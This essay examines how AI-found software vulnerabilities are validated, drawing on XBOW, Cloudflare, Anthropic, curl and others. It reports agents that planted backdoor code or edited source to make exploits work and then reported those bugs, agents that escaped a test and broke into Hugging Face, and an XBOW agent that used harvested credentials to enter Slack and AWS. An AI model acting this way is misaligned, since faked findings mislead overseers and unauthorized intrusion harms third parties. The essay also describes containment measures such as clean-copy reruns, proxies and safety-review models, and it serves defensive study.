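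Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, offered a better explanation than the popularity of XSS. Ellis noted that the flaws such tools find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm with a program. A company that reports only what its validators can confirm will mostly find the types of flaws it has validators for. Validation reduces false positives partly by narrowing the search, and flaws that the checks do not cover become false negatives. For business-logic vulnerabilities, Dolan-Gavitt suggests in the talk that future work could use agents that plant canaries.

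XBOW has since had some success against harder targets. The company says that in October 2026 one of its researchers, working with agents, combined three previously unknown flaws in Chrome to escape the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The work took six days, and Google paid $250,000 for it. Because a skilled researcher took part, the result doesn't show what the agents could have done alone.

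Critics also discounted the ranking because many of the reports went to disclosure programmes, which accept reports but generally pay nothing. XBOW confirmed in its post that most of the 303 triaged reports came from such programmes. Dolan-Gavitt did not discuss pay in his comments that day, but de Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties had earned less than the agents cost to run. A high ranking proves less when it rests on unpaid programmes, because professional hunters have less reason to compete there, though payment has no bearing on whether a flaw is real. HackerOne has since separated companies from individuals on its leaderboards.

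The strongest complaint concerns the missing paper. Dolan-Gavitt called scepticism "totally reasonable" when so much money was involved, and said he would try to find time to write a paper to accompany the talk. The paper seems never to have appeared, and XBOW (2025) provided only the slides in its account of the conference a week later. The company has published traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did, for some of its finds. A reader can use a trace to check that one exploit worked, but can't use the published traces to work out how often the validators are wrong, because XBOW chose which ones to publish.

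## Whether models can check their own findings, and what trust requires

### A temporary limit or a permanent one

Dolan-Gavitt and XBOW have made different claims about whether a model could ever check its own findings. In the talk, Dolan-Gavitt treats poor self-checking as a weakness of current models and notes on a slide, "This may change in the future!" Dolan-Gavitt's reason is that models from Google and OpenAI had just won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by verifying their own work.

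In a post for XBOW on hallucinated vulnerabilities, Albert Ziegler argues that the limit is permanent. In his account, a vulnerability exists only if someone can exploit it on a real system, and a language model doesn't observe that system. The model doesn't measure response times or confirm that an input changed anything. "Even a perfect reasoning engine" would lack these facts, so validation has to happen outside the model.

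That is true of a model that only reads code and writes an answer, but an agent can run tests and see the results. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, tried Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), the model wrote code to trigger a suspected flaw, compiled it and ran it. If nothing happened, it read the failure, changed its hypothesis and tried again. An agent with the right tools can also do two of the deterministic checks Ziegler gives as examples, measuring a delay and watching for an outgoing request.

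But an agent can also create the bug it reports. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who studies how well models find vulnerabilities, described a common failure in the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast interview *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). Early in a session, the model adds debugging code that lets it log in without permission. Much later, after condensing its notes several times, it finds this code and reports it as a flaw. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edit the source code to make their exploit work, then report the bug they created.

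In both cases the exploit really ran, but on a program that nobody else uses. Carlini and Cloudflare solve this by repeating the test on a clean copy. Their experience supports the view that validation has to happen where the agent making the claim can't interfere. This is a weaker version of Ziegler's conclusion, and it doesn't rule out using another model as the validator.

A year after the olympiad comparison, models were far better at mathematics, but a deterministic checker was still the quickest way to settle whether a very long proof was right. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which ordinary software checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after also confirming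 that it proved the statement experts had vetted. A month earlier OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrawn three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Dolan-Gavitt's position also seems to have changed little. XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, a summary of a podcast interview, lists topics including why deterministic validation "remains essential today" and where models may eventually replace it.

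### Where ordinary code runs out

Memory errors are the easiest flaws to check without AI, because developers can build a C or C++ program with a detector that stops the program when a memory error occurs. In May 2025 Dolan-Gavitt, writing as moyix, explained that with this check an agent can't change the software and has to find an input that triggers the flaw. The detector reports whether the input did so.

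Carlini's team at Anthropic used this method on the Firefox browser. The model searched one copy for an input that set off the detector, and the team then tried the input on another copy in a separate virtual machine. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that the team sent 122 such inputs to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which confirmed every one as a bug, but only about 22 received a CVE. The detector could prove that a memory error had occurred, but Mozilla still had to decide which bugs were serious enough to list as vulnerabilities.

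A crash can also come from code outside the program being tested. An earlier project of Carlini's used OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs through small pieces of connecting code. The model sometimes found a bug in the connecting code instead of the program. The detector correctly reported a memory error, but ordinary users would never run the code that caused it.

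Business-logic vulnerabilities have no such detector. In the January 2026 comment that called some verifiers "perfect", moyix also asked how anyone would write a script to "detect a logic bug in an arbitrary application". A common example is the insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, in which an application opens whatever record a user requests by number without checking that the user is allowed to see it. If Alice changes the number in a web address from 17 to 18 and sees Bob's invoice, this is a vulnerability if Bob is a stranger, but the application is working properly if Alice is the manager who approves his invoices. The request and the response may be identical in both cases. XBOW's *What Is Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)* (2026) places these flaws in "the gap between what an application accepts and what it should allow".

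XBOW (2026) wrote in May that IDORs can't be validated deterministically, so its first validator for them had a model list the arguments for and against a finding being a vulnerability, then decide. XBOW's claim is a little too strong, since a canary in one user's invoice would prove that another user had read it, and XBOW had used manually planted canaries this way on Redmine. But someone first has to supply the rule that the other user shouldn't read the invoice.

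XBOW now uses software to supply the rule too. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, explains that the company judges complex business-logic findings against a "generated threat model", which sets out who might attack a system and what the system should stop them from doing. A person can read and correct the assumptions in a written threat model, which is an advantage over asking a model for a verdict on each finding. But if the threat model wrongly forbids managers from opening their employees' invoices, every such invoice a manager opens will look like a vulnerability, and repeating the request won't reveal the mistake. Ciccone gives no error rate for these checks.

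### Setting one model against another

Model-based validation usually means asking a second agent to disprove the first agent's findings. How much this helps depends on the resources the second agent has.

PentesterLab reports that when the bug-bounty hunters Joseph Thacker and JD added an agent to disprove their bot's findings, the false share fell only from roughly 80% to around 60%. If the agent kept all of the roughly 20 real findings in every original 100, it must have cut the false ones from about 80 to 30, since 30 is 60% of the remaining 50. The agent thus rejected more than half of the false findings but still left a list that was mostly wrong, much as the base-rate argument would predict. The bot eventually did better, with programmes closing only 14 of its 126 reported vulnerabilities as informative or not applicable, so the pair must have improved the search or filtered its output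 further.

Cloudflare combines disproving agents with ordinary code. According to Cloudflare, a finding has to get through several stages:

1. The agent that found the flaw states who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses.
2. Ordinary code confirms that the files named in the report exist and that the proposed test and repair are readable as code.
3. A separate agent tries to disprove the finding. It can't report any flaws of its own.
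4. The test has to demonstrate the flaw on the original, unedited code. If it doesn't, Cloudflare treats the finding as fake.
5. A different model checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in Cloudflare's live systems.

Running the test on the original code catches an agent that has planted its own bug, but a test can succeed without showing a real vulnerability. Cloudflare's agents have reported a critical vulnerability because a function designed to execute commands did so. A program that only runs the test would accept this report, so something also has to judge whether the attack makes sense. Cloudflare uses a model for this.

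By June 2026, the search had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 (58%) survived validation. Cloudflare merged these with another tool's findings, removed duplicates and low-risk entries, and passed 7,245 to its engineers. It doesn't say how many the engineers rejected, so the figures don't show how often the checks are right. The share of candidates rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to giving its agents better background information, but a more lenient validator would have produced the same fall.

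Carlini uses a similar arrangement for web applications, where no memory detector can help. A separate instance of the model receives each report and a clean copy of the software, and tries to reproduce the flaw. The search found what Carlini says was the first critical vulnerability in the history of Ghost, a popular publishing system. The flaw let an outsider take over the administrator's account.

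A second model had taken over much of the sorting. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that models had become good enough to trust for this most of the time, and that people would probably rely on them more. But Carlini was "very paranoid the model is just going to lie to me" and still reproduced these findings by hand before reporting them.

### How often people agree with the models

Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026, human reviewers at outside security firms had checked 6,376 of its models' 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94.2%. The candidates include every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the models produced, before anyone sorted them. The high confirmation rate is strong evidence that the many false reports in 2025 were not a permanent feature of language models.

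It is weaker evidence that deterministic checks have become unnecessary. The firms reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious. About two-thirds of the CVEs on the public list concern memory errors, which an agent can confirm with a detector as it works. The models may well do worse on business-logic vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's "confirmed" figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a project doesn't intend to fix, sometimes because they fall outside its threat model (*About this dashboard*, 2026). XBOW's record on HackerOne would also look much better by this standard, since 208 duplicates and some of the reports marked informative would count as successes.

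Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubted the rate for another reason. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. When Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger, it listed 202 findings as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate. Those counts look bad beside a claimed rate above 90%, but readers can't tell from the withdrawals how many findings were false, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit creates a new entry.

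In *ignore the slop* (2026), curl maintainer Stenberg writes that the invented reports he complained of a year earlier have been "practically gone" since the spring. The project now gets more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, and AI plays some part in all of them. In April, Stenberg put the share confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, up from about 5% in mid-2025. Many of the others describe real bugs that don't threaten security.

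Better models are probably one cause of curl's recovery. Another may be that curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January, which removed a reason to send bad ones. Stenberg also notes that reports now often include a good demonstration that triggers the problem. Dolan-Gavitt asks for this kind of evidence, so curl's recovery doesn't show that models' claims have become reliable without it.

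Someone with access to Mythos Preview also scanned curl in May and sent Stenberg the results. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities after rechecking each one by reading the source code. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned. Five findings are too few to establish a rate, but the three errors again concerned what the software was supposed to do, and rereading the code didn't correct them.

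### What a validated finding leaves open

A validator can confirm a finding without showing that the search was complete. Ciccone warns that models give up easily and may stop once they have found something promising. A single run of Cloudflare's early system found about half as many bugs as several runs together. Cloudflare doesn't claim a false-negative rate because nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. Some of its searches also ended without findings because a request to the model had failed and the error message came back as ordinary text, which made the task look finished. Cloudflare now repeats any search that finds nothing.

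In March 2026, moyix pointed out that looking only for memory errors limits a developer who wants code free of all security problems, but not an attacker who needs just one good flaw.

Severity also needs a separate judgement. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the assessed findings as high or critical, though the model had given all of them one of those ratings. Overrated findings are still real vulnerabilities, so a validator that tests only whether an exploit works will let them through, and they can delay more urgent repairs.

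A successful result also doesn't show that the agent behaved safely. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they expected to find material about the test. A check that only compared the agents' answers with the correct ones could have passed them.

XBOW's *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* responds that people who design a test should make sure that passing it does no harm. To prove an SQL injection, for example, a careless test might require retrieving the table of usernames, which would expose customers' data. XBOW's timing check only makes the database pause. A canary is also harmless, because reading a planted string reveals nobody's secrets.

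Giving an agent a harmless goal still doesn't control how it reaches that goal, as an accident in XBOW's own laboratory showed. The company had built a tool to assess how much damage an attacker could do after finding a flaw, but forgot to turn on the tool's safety controls. An agent that had gained the ability to run commands collected login details, used them to get into the workplace chat service Slack, and started listing its users and channels. It then looked through an account at Amazon's cloud service.

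XBOW now relies on controls outside the agent. A proxy between the agent and the target blocks requests to domains the customer hasn't authorised, and a separate model reviews every action for safety. The split resembles the one between memory errors and business logic, since software can enforce a list of permitted domains, but deciding whether an action would cause harm takes judgement. The safety of XBOW's tests therefore depends partly on a model, even where the validation of XBOW's findings does not.

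People still have to list the permitted targets and decide what to do with the results. At the software company Elastic, models analyse the claim in each bug-bounty report, challenge their own conclusions and, where necessary, reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. This costs about $2 for a typical report, and a person makes the final decision on every report.

Disclosure and repair have become the slowest steps. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly. Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on curl's queue, verifying each claim, judging its importance, writing the fix and drafting a public notice.

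Models can also write repairs, and a simple deterministic test helps check them. The test demonstrates the flaw, so it should fail before the repair and pass afterwards. Passing the test doesn't prove that the rest of the program still works. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the bug but quietly broke something else. A person at Cloudflare now has to review each repair before it is applied.
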